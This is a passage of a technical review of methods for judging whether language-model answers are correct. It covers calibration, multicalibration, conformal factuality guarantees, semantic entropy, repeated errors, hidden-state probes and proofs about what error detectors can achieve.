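Judging their own answers with P(True) was harder still for the models. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples helped mainly by improving calibration, and did less to improve AUROC, which measures how well P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones. On short-answer tasks, showing a model five of its own answers to the same question before it judged one of them improved its judgments.

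Post-training can also disturb calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that models were badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. Dividing the models' scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed this on three tests. For a choice between "true" and "false", this division moves all the probabilities towards 50% without changing their order, so AUROC stays the same.

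Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures for open models in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They collected free-form answers to MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and scored each answer in several ways.

| Confidence score | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC | Gemma-3-27B: ECE | Gemma-3-27B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.219 | 0.807 | 0.197 | 0.707 |
| Stated percentage | 0.160 | 0.805 | 0.160 | 0.738 |

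These scores were off by 16 to 22 percentage points on average, yet they contained information about which answers were correct. An evaluator with labelled answers can correct much of the error by measuring how often the model is right at each confidence value. For example, if its "95%" answers are right 80% of the time, the evaluator can treat "95%" as 80%. Xiao and colleagues did this for a predictor they had trained on past answers, which lowered its ECE for Gemma from 0.029 to 0.016 and left its AUROC at 0.865.

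### A thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right, and assigns every answer a confidence of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the answers at that confidence are correct. But the correct and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Now suppose the model gives a confidence of 0.9 to 500 answers, of which 450 are correct, and 0.5 to the other 500, of which 250 are correct. It is still perfectly calibrated. There are 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 450 × 250 = 112,500 pairs, and the two tie in 450 × 50 + 250 × 250 = 85,000. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (112,500 + 42,500)/210,000, or about 0.74.

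The 500 answers at 0.9 may differ in reliability. Suppose 250 are about well-known people and are all correct, while the other 250 are about obscure people and only 200 are correct. Overall accuracy is 90%, so calibration doesn't reveal the difference. A finer score could give 1 to the well-known group and 0.8 to the obscure one.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
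| 0.9 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.170 |
| 1, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.165 |
| 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Unlike ECE, it improves when calibrated confidence better separates correct answers from wrong ones.

All four scores are calibrated because each gives every group of answers its true average accuracy. This is the grouping problem, in which calibration constrains the average accuracy of answers that share a confidence, but not how much those answers differ. It also makes ECE a weak basis for comparing methods. Gemma-3-27B got 78.8% of its MMLU questions right, so a constant confidence of 0.788 would have had an ECE near zero, lower than that of P(True) or the stated percentages, while containing no information about any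 particular answer.

The difference matters when a system uses its confidence to decide whether to answer. Suppose a developer will accept an error rate of at most 5%. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, even the answers in the better group are wrong 10% of the time, so the system must decline every question. With the finer score, it can answer the 250 questions at confidence 1.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found such a floor for Ministral 8B, one of the four small open models they tested. On biomedical questions, using scores based on how spread out its answers were, the model had to decline nearly every question to bring its error rate down to 15%. For Qwen3 4B on trivia questions, semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, had a respectable AUROC of 0.84. Yet it was near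 zero for a large share of the questions, including some that the model answered correctly and others that it answered wrongly.

A probe that Phillips and colleagues trained on Qwen's hidden states gave different scores to these seemingly identical cases, and often rated the wrong answers as riskier. The probe used hidden states from the question alone, before the model had answered, so it may have learned which questions are hard. It also learned from labelled answers, which semantic entropy does not use. The experiment therefore shows that the group contained answers of differing reliability, but not that only internal evidence could have separated them.

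### One answer, many groups

Dividing a group raises the problem of how to choose the division. Take the answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, with a confidence of 0.8, and some invented track records:

| Group that contains the answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| All answers with confidence 0.8 | 80% |
| Birthplace answers with confidence 0.8 | 88% |
| Birthplace answers about US presidents | 97% |
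| Birthplace answers about people with strong ties to another city | 35% |

All four figures can be accurate, yet each supports a different degree of trust in the same answer. Narrower groups seem more relevant, but the last two groups only partly overlap, so neither is a narrower version of the other. Few checked answers belong to both. The narrowest possible group contains only this answer, so its accuracy is either 0% or 100%, and an evaluator can find out which only by checking where Obama was born.

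Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it affects most theories of probability, not just those that define probabilities as frequencies. He held that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. On this view, an answer has one probability of being correct given that it is about a president and another given that the person has ties elsewhere, but no single true probability. He conceded that this doesn't settle which conditional probability someone should act on.

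A partial remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many groups at once. If 𝒢 is a collection of groups, which may overlap, the condition is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\; x \in G) = p \quad \text{for every } G \in \mathcal{G}$$

An algorithm can achieve this approximately by looking for a group and a confidence level where average confidence differs from accuracy. It shifts the confidence of those answers to close the gap, and repeats until no large gap remains. If the collection of groups includes people with strong ties to a city other than their birthplace, the model can no longer give 0.8 confidence to birthplace answers about them when only 35% are correct.

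An evaluator still has to choose the groups, and each group needs enough labelled answers to estimate its accuracy. In the thousand-question example, multicalibration would separate well-known from obscure people only if one of the groups captured that difference. The method works the same way whether the evaluator defines groups by topic, answer length or a pattern in the hidden states. The grouping problem remains within the finest groups it uses.

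### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of turning any score, however badly calibrated, into a guarantee about an error rate. Statisticians developed it for predictions such as a range for a patient's change in blood pressure. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it to written answers, which often mix true and false claims. Their method removes doubtful claims until those that remain are all true with a chosen probability:

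1. Collect n questions like the ones users will ask. The model answers them, software splits each answer into separate claims, and people mark each claim true or false.
2. Score every claim. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's scores counts how many of five further answers contain the same claim.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes all of its false claims.
4. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, sort the n cut-offs from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
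5. When a new answer arrives, delete every claim that scores below this cut-off and join the rest into a text.

For example, suppose an answer about Abraham Lincoln claims that he was the sixteenth president (score 5), that he led the country in the Civil War (score 4) and that he was born in Idaho (score 2). The claim about Idaho is false, so the lowest safe cut-off is just above 2. If that claim had scored 5, the cut-off would have to be above 5, which would delete all three claims.

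If no cut-offs tie, the probability that the filtered answer contains no false claim satisfies

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Here is the proof for 99 labelled answers and α = 0.1, where the method uses the 90th lowest cut-off. The new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, which is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that its cut-off is no higher than the cut-off in use, and if so, the filter removes every false claim.

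That argument relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 questions is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability can fail if users start asking about other subjects. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models that receive reference texts with each question, and found that the guarantee broke down when the questions differed from the labelled ones.

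Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem holds even if the scores are unrelated to truth, as with the random scores they included as a baseline. A poor score makes the filter delete more claims, including true ones, but the filter still meets its target because an empty answer contains no false claims and so counts as a success. The guarantee is therefore no evidence that the score separates true claims from false ones, which has to be judged by how much of the text survives the filter.

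The early results were encouraging by that test. Mohri and Hashimoto hand-checked GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. Most of its short biographies contained at least one false claim. The filter, which counted repetitions across answers, raised the share of biographies free of false claims to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On search-engine questions, it raised the share of answers free of false claims by about 15 percentage points by deleting a quarter of the claims.

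Stricter targets remove more of the answer. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across their medical questions, the repetition score kept an average of 24% of the claims at the 90% level, and a trained combination of four scores kept 39%. Chen and colleagues also found that high targets often produced empty answers. In their tests, small models that check whether a reference text supports a claim did at least as well as large models that rate their confidence in the claim, with less than a hundredth of the computation. This supports the view that much of the ability to identify reliable claims can come from knowledge of the subject.

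The guarantee also applies only to truth as recorded in the labels. In their large experiments, Cherian and colleagues used a language model to label the claims, so they could guarantee only agreement with that model's labels.

### Average guarantees and particular groups

Conformal prediction has the same grouping problem because its guarantee is an average over all questions. Cherian and colleagues showed this with biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They counted a filtered biography as a success if it contained at most three false claims, and they grouped the people by how often their pages were viewed. Mohri and Hashimoto's method met its target on average but was substantially less reliable for people whose pages had few views.

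Their alternative fits a cut-off that varies with features of the question, so the guarantee holds separately in each group the evaluator specifies. It kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about rare ones. They also let the promised probability vary between questions, with a guarantee close to multicalibration. For example, if some answers to medical questions from one source have promised probabilities between 70% and 80%, about 70% to 80% of those answers should be free of false claims.

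Later methods have the same limits. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also offers guarantees by group and notes that a filter can meet its target while keeping too few claims to be useful. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) still states its guarantee as an average over questions.

### Why the groups cannot shrink to one

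Ideally, we would have a guarantee for every individual question. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why methods that assume nothing about the distribution of the data cannot usefully offer one. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, had proved that any such method with this guarantee would give useless predictions. For a quantity such as blood pressure, its predicted ranges would be infinitely long on average at almost every input. The labelled data contain no other case exactly like the new one, so the new case could be an exception.

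Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that predictions be 95% reliable in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to limit failures to 0.5% of the whole population, since they can then affect at most 5% of any tenth of it. They proved that no assumption-free method can do essentially better, so predictions that are 95% reliable in every such subgroup must be about as broad as predictions that are 99.5% reliable overall. Useful guarantees are possible when the evaluator limits the groups in advance, for example to age bands, and has enough data for them.

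A related theorem in Barber (2020), *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, applies directly to answers that are either right or wrong. It concerns intervals for the probability of a binary outcome given one particular input, such as a 65% to 75% chance that a particular answer is correct. Every answer might have a 70% chance of being correct, or 70% of the answers might be certain to be correct and the rest certain to be wrong, with no pattern to which is which. If no question ever repeats, labelled answers look the same in both cases, so an interval that is valid in both must often extend to 0 or 1. When every answer has a 70% chance of being correct, Barber's formula gives a 90% interval an average length of at least 0.83, however many labelled answers there are.

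These theorems don't cover inputs that recur exactly, such as popular questions, but an evaluator can check the answers to those. The theorems hold whatever the inputs are, so the same limits would apply if an evaluator used the model's hidden state as the input instead of the question. They therefore don't support the idea that internal evidence succeeds where outputs fail. An evaluator can get around these limits by assuming something about which cases are alike, such as that error rates change gradually between similar questions. A theory of what the model represents might justify such an assumption, but so might knowledge of the subject matter.

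### Relying on a single answer

A company that processes 10,000 answers with a valid 90% guarantee can expect no more than about 1,000 of them to contain a false claim, and can plan for that number without knowing which answers are affected. The overall rate can mislead someone who reads only one answer. Barber and colleagues describe a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25. A 22-year-old patient who knows only the overall figure has reason to trust the prediction, but loses that reason on learning that the predictions could be wrong for everyone in their age group.

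A person who has no other relevant information about an answer can therefore sensibly start from the group's guarantee. The guarantee applies to the group rather than to the individual answer, so further information can override it without showing that it was false. Even if exactly 80% of the model's answers at that confidence are correct, a reader who knows that this model tends to confuse birthplaces with cities where people later lived should put the chance that Obama was born in Chicago well below 0.8.

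## Agreement among repeated answers

A reader who knows nothing about a model's past errors can still test an answer by asking the same question again. Suppose the model says Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, then in Denver, then in Leeds. At most one of these answers is right, and the variation suggests the model is making them up, since a model that had learned the fact would keep giving the same answer even with random sampling.

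In the birthday example, one model spread its guesses about unfamiliar people evenly over the calendar. If it sampled its answers from those same probabilities, asking it ten times for one person's birthday would produce ten different dates about 88% of the time. The model with a single invented date for each person would give the same date all ten times. Repeating a question therefore exposes an invented answer only if the model gives different answers.

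### Entropy over meanings

Counting distinct strings would overstate the variation, because one claim can have several wordings. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined the method and tested it widely. It has four steps:

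1. Ask the model the same question several times with random sampling turned on. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers in their main tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be too. A language model judges this in the context of the question.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, averaging over tokens so that long answers don't lose out, and rescale the totals to sum to 1.
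4. Compute the entropy of the groups, where p(c) is the probability of meaning c:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

An evaluator who sees only the repeated answers, not their token probabilities, can set p(c) to the share of answers in group c. In the tests, this discrete version performed about as well as the one that uses token probabilities.

Suppose ten answers about Johnston's birthplace fall into groups of six, three and one by meaning. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, even if all ten are wrong.

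The grouping step can separate answers that agree or merge answers that differ. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" and "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups because the year doesn't entail the day, so a correct answer looked uncertain. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the same Oxford group, OATML, describes a case where the software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent in answers to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames.

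### Arbitrary errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and school arithmetic. They withheld the reference passages that came with some questions, because the models made too few errors with them. Each model gave one answer at a very low temperature, which the researchers marked right or wrong, and ten more at a higher temperature, which they used to compute the entropy. The table shows average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

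| Score | Uses marked answers? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Up to 20, as examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | No | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the final hidden state | Yes | 0.687 |

The trained classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no training, and its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

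For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the text into 150 claims. Software wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The discrete version of semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than both P(True) and simply asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

They claim only to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They exclude misconceptions learned from the training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. But their test counted errors of every kind, so the score of 0.790 may understate how well the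 method detects confabulations.

Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations are a principal category of error. They reason that the trained classifier did worse than semantic entropy even though it can also detect other kinds of error. The inference is weak because the classifier learned from only 400 questions per dataset and read a single hidden state, so it may simply have been a poor one. Counting how many errors repeat gives better evidence.

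### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, made such a count. They took the answer each model gave when it chose the most probable token at every step, then sampled fifteen more at a temperature of 0.5. They classed a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all fifteen others had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. The counts below are for TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions.

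| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
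| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors. Self-consistent errors became more common as models grew to 7 or 8 billion parameters, then levelled off or fell somewhat. Their share of all errors rose with every increase in size, but most errors were still inconsistent even in the largest models.

These counts depend on the temperature. Suppose a model asked for Obama's birthplace gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.8 and "Honolulu" 0.2. At a temperature of 1, fifteen samples would all be "Chicago" about 4% of the time. At 0.5, the probability of "Chicago" rises to 0.94, and all fifteen would be "Chicago" about 40% of the time. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues count as self-consistent would therefore vary at the higher temperature that Farquhar and colleagues used.

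Tan and colleagues found a likely source for one self-consistent error. When asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, a model kept answering aluminium instead of magnesium, a mistake that also appears in blogs and informal articles. In another case, a model said the Moon is new when the Earth is between it and the Sun, which is when the Moon is full. The researchers can't confirm the cause of either error without access to the training data.

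They then tested four types of detector on Llama-3.1-8B, two Qwen models and a Mistral model. One test set contained only self-consistent errors and another only inconsistent ones, with equal numbers of errors and of correct answers in each. These are average AUROCs over the four models and two datasets:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
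| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy failed almost directly because of how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. They selected wrong answers that never varied, so nearly all have an entropy of zero. Some correct answers do vary, which makes them look less reliable than the errors and pushes the AUROC below 0.5. The other results are more informative because the selection did not require token probability, P(True) or the probes to do worse. All of them did, though the probes still detected many of the errors.

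Tan and colleagues improved detection by having a second model read the answer and training another probe on that model's hidden states. Different models seldom repeat the same mistake. Each of the five other models they checked also made self-consistent errors on between 5% and 14% of the TriviaQA questions where Qwen2.5-7B had made them. Adding Llama-3.1-70B as the second model raised the AUROC on these errors from 0.87 to 0.95, while adding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model raised it by less than 0.01. The larger model probably knew more of the answers. If so, the gain supports the rival view that an evaluator needs to know the subject, even though this method gets that knowledge from hidden states.

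### Questions that nobody can answer

A model may also repeat an answer because it has a default guess. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) reports that models asked for an obscure person's occupation sometimes settle on a common answer such as "politician" and give it confidently every time. Chauhan sorts errors by whether the answer repeats and whether its tokens have high probability, and predicts which detectors can catch each kind.

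| | Answer varies | Answer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Agreement scores and a judge | Only an independently trained judge |
| Low token probability | All three | Token probability and a judge |

Chauhan looked for a case where all three fail by giving 500 unanswerable questions to GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Llama-3-8B. The correct response was to express uncertainty or say that the question has no known answer. The models did so 7% to 12% of the time, and Chauhan describes the other responses as confident fabrications. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5, and the best reached 0.528. P(True) fell to 0.331, from 0.675 on trivia questions. Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot of methods that use only outputs, and argues that they have nothing to detect when a model confidently repeats its fabrications.

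The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the scores suggest. Responses counted as correct only if they contained a phrase from a list, such as "I don't know" or "cannot be determined". "Nobody has ever counted them" would therefore count as a fabrication, even though it might be a sensible reply. The low score for P(True) may have a similar cause, since a model asked whether "I don't know" is a true answer could well say no.

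It is also unclear how often the fabrications repeated. For GPT-4o and Gemini, Chauhan measured repetition by whether responses matched word for word. Since none did, every response got the same score, and the sorting procedure put them all in the "repeats" column. The evidence for Llama is better because Chauhan scored whether its responses contradicted each other. By that score, 62% of them fell in the cell for repeated answers with high token probability.

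Chauhan also trained a probe on Llama's answers to trivia questions and applied it to the unanswerable ones. The probe performed at chance on the last layer, with an AUROC of 0.43, but reached 0.63 on layer 8. Of the four layers tested, only layer 8 remained distinguishable from chance after correction for multiple tests, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.73. This is preliminary evidence, from one model and only 36 correct responses, that hidden states contain a weak signal that the outputs lack.

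### Uncertainty and ignorance

Entropy measures uncertainty, meaning how widely a model's answers spread, while ignorance is a lack of information about the right answer. A model that always guesses "politician" is ignorant without being uncertain. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses two sentences about lakes to show that a model can also be uncertain without being ignorant. If a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland and gives "Finland" a probability of 5%, the low probability is a warning, because the lake is in Sweden. If it writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and gives "lakes" a probability of 5%, nothing is wrong, because the rest of the probability may have gone to "landscapes" or "cities", which would also be true.

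Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from ignorance and aleatoric when it comes from having several acceptable continuations. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate the two, but Ahdritz and colleagues proposed a way to do so using token probabilities. The evaluator completes a sentence with one of the model's candidate answers, adds it to the prompt, and asks the model to complete the same sentence again. After reading "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", a model that lacks the answer but has learned that only one answer is correct should copy "Norway". After reading "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", it should still assign probability to other words.

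On Llama models, this test identified the type of uncertainty with an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with about 0.55 for plain entropy. The labels came from a larger model, on the assumption that the smaller model lacked knowledge wherever it was uncertain and the larger one was not. The test failed on Pythia models, which tended to copy whatever text they were given. Still, on Llama models, a better output statistic recovered a distinction that entropy had missed.

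Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, first released in 2025, explain why entropy works when a question has one right answer. They measure a model's ignorance by comparing its distribution over answers, p, with the true distribution, p*:

$$\text{ignorance} = \sum_{a} p^*(a)\,\ln\frac{p^*(a)}{p(a)}$$

With a single right answer, the model's ignorance reduces to −ln p(right answer). High entropy then guarantees some ignorance. When ten answers split 6, 3 and 1, no answer has a probability above 0.6, so the model's ignorance is at least −ln 0.6, or 0.51, whichever answer is right.

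Low entropy doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, but a model that performs well on average can't be confidently wrong very often. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of at least 0.95 on half of its questions. Each time that answer is wrong, the model's ignorance (the negative log of the probability it gave the correct answer) is at least −ln 0.05, or about 3. If its average ignorance over all questions is 0.3, confident errors can make up at most 10% of all its answers, and so at most 20% of its confident ones. This calculation requires the model's average ignorance, which can't be determined from repeated answers alone.

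When a question has several right answers, neither argument applies. Tomov and colleagues give the example of naming one component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen). A model that divides its answers evenly among the three has an entropy of 1.1 and is never wrong. A model that divides its answers evenly among three options, only one of them right, has the same entropy but is wrong two-thirds of the time. Any score computed from those three probabilities alone must be the same for both models.

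To test this, Tomov and colleagues used 468 questions from one dataset and 2,553 from another, most of them with several right answers. They estimated p* from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the subject of the question. The table shows how often each method correctly ranked two questions by the model's ignorance; chance would give 0.5. The ranges cover six models.

| Method | One right answer | 468 ambiguous questions | 2,553 ambiguous questions |
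|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Access to hidden states did not solve the problem. But a model can be ignorant in this sense without being wrong. A model that answers "oxygen" 98% of the time counts as very ignorant because it differs greatly from Wikipedia's nearly even split, although its answer is always right. For someone who wants to separate right answers from wrong ones, the practical lesson is only that high entropy causes false alarms on questions with several right answers.

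### The clustering critique

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty are just unsupervised clustering. Clustering algorithms group unlabeled items by similarity. They can measure how tight a group is, but not whether it corresponds to anything real. Semantic entropy groups answers in the same way, so Chen, Da and colleagues conclude that it measures consistency and cannot detect a confident falsehood. They extend the argument to P(True) and to methods that build a graph of similarities between answers.

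The description fits semantic entropy well, since grouping answers is one of its steps, but it fits P(True) poorly, because P(True) judges one answer at a time. The evidence offered is a plot of a model's hidden states in which answers with high and low P(True) occupy different regions. The model computes P(True) from its hidden states, so some separation is expected whether or not the method clusters anything.

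Chen, Da and colleagues also compared which questions different methods rank as most uncertain. They took the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty under each method, then divided the number of questions in both methods' sets by the number in at least one. The result for semantic entropy and P(True) was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for random selection. The two methods mostly selected different questions, but this does not show that both are wrong, because each might catch errors that the other misses.

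A measure of consistency can also be evidence of correctness if the two usually occur together, just as smoke detectors are useful because smoke usually accompanies fire. Chen, Da and colleagues argue that this stops being true where reliability matters most. Average scores such as AUROC can hide the failure because easy cases dominate them. Tan and colleagues' results support them on this point.

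They propose measuring the share of errors a method catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. This test is demanding, but it mixes stable and unstable errors, so a method could do well by catching only unstable ones. Scoring the two kinds separately, as Tan and colleagues did, shows directly when a method misses stable errors.

They mainly propose tying uncertainty to the facts, using labelled answers, code that either runs or fails, and checks of individual claims against outside sources. They approve of classifiers trained on hidden states because the training uses correctness labels, not because hidden states have special status. Their critique therefore gives more support to the views that evaluators lack labelled errors or knowledge of the subject than to the view that evaluators need an account of what the model represents.

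### When agreement is still evidence

Agreement is evidence that an answer is right to the extent that right answers repeat more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. When an evaluator asks the questions again, the model repeats 60 of its 70 right answers and 6 of its 30 wrong ones. Of the 66 repeated answers, 60 are right (91%), compared with 10 of the 34 that changed (29%). If the model had repeated all 30 wrong answers instead, only 67% of the repeated answers would be right, slightly below its overall accuracy of 70%.

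The counts by Tan and colleagues suggest that the models they tested are closer to the first case. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.52 on self-consistent ones. Since 21% of the model's errors were self-consistent, the AUROC on all its errors would be about 0.84. If half of the errors were self-consistent, the AUROC would be about 0.72.

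Agreement among repeated answers may be a weaker sign of reliability in stronger models. In Chauhan's tests on trivia questions, a score based on semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 for Llama-3-8B but only 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Part of the drop could come from the grading, which marked an answer wrong unless it contained the reference wording. An accurate model makes few real errors, so correct answers in unexpected wording can make up a larger share of its recorded errors, and the model may well repeat those answers. Newer models also still make some errors that vary between answers, since the two-answer filter that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested reduced errors in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

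## What can be proved about detecting errors

The experiments on repeated answers tested particular scores on particular models, so a better score might still catch the errors those scores missed. A proof can rule out a whole class of detectors, and one such proof needs almost no mathematics.

### A fact that changes overnight

Suppose a user asks a model on Monday who the prime minister of a certain country is, and the model answers correctly. That evening a new prime minister takes office. On Tuesday the user sends the same prompt. The model's weights have not changed, so it computes the same hidden states and token probabilities and is just as likely to give Monday's answer, which is now false.

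Any score that an evaluator computes from the model and the prompt alone has the form

$$s = f(M, x)$$

where M is the model and x is the prompt. Neither has changed, so the score hasn't changed either. The function f can be as elaborate as the evaluator likes. It can draw a thousand answers and compute their semantic entropy, or read every hidden state in every layer. If it uses random sampling, its results will vary from run to run, but they will vary in the same way on both days.

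This limits probes as much as output statistics. Once trained, a probe is a fixed function of the hidden states. An evaluator could retrain it on labels collected on Tuesday, and the new probe might reject the old name, but the news of the resignation would have come from the labels, not the model.

Adding the date to the prompt changes x, but x still doesn't include news of the resignation. If the prime minister had stayed in office, the model and the dated prompt would have been the same. A model that searches the web has an advantage because the news becomes part of its input.

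Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, points out that an answer's truth depends on facts outside the model, so no internal quantity can settle it in the worst case. He adds that internal signals still predict errors on average. Most facts don't change quickly and models learn from mostly accurate text, so confident answers tend to be true. Every detector that uses only the model and the prompt relies on some correlation like this between the model and the world, and such a correlation isn't guaranteed to hold.

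Comparing answers with outside evidence doesn't remove the problem completely. Karpowicz also proves that support and truth are independent, so an answer can follow from the evidence and be false, or be true without following from it. For example, if an official is replaced on Tuesday, a government directory printed on Monday still supports an answer that names the old one.

### Detecting outdated answers

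Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested detectors on facts of this sort. They wrote 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies, and took the answers from an April 2026 copy of the database Wikidata. For six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, they tried to predict whether each fact had changed since the model's training data ended. These are average AUROCs over the six models:

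| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 |
| Probe trained on whether answers were correct | 0.53 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.57 |
| Probe trained on whether facts had changed | 0.89 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Elbadry and colleagues' conclusion that no existing method can detect outdated answers. The test measured how well each method detected that a fact had changed, not that an answer was wrong, and the models were often wrong about facts that had not changed. Across the whole dataset, Llama-2 answered 279 questions about unchanged facts correctly and 1,741 incorrectly. A perfect detector of wrong answers would flag all 1,741, so it would do badly at identifying changed facts.

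Entropy partly separated outdated answers from correct ones. It averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 when the model named a former holder of a post, and 2.93 when it named someone who had never held the post. About 31% of the outdated answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if entropy carried no information. An evaluator who relied on entropy would still miss many outdated answers.

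The probe's success is consistent with the argument about the prime minister. The probe learned from the 2026 labels which hidden states tend to accompany posts whose holders have changed. If a prime minister had resigned the day after Elbadry and colleagues copied the database, the probe's score would have stayed the same.

They argue that the probe detects what each model has learned, not just the topic of the question. They gave pairs of models identical prompts about changes that happened after one model's training data ended but before the other's did. For every pair, the model with the older data received the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. However, each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on when that model's data ended, so the difference in scores could come partly from the probes.

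### Limited memory

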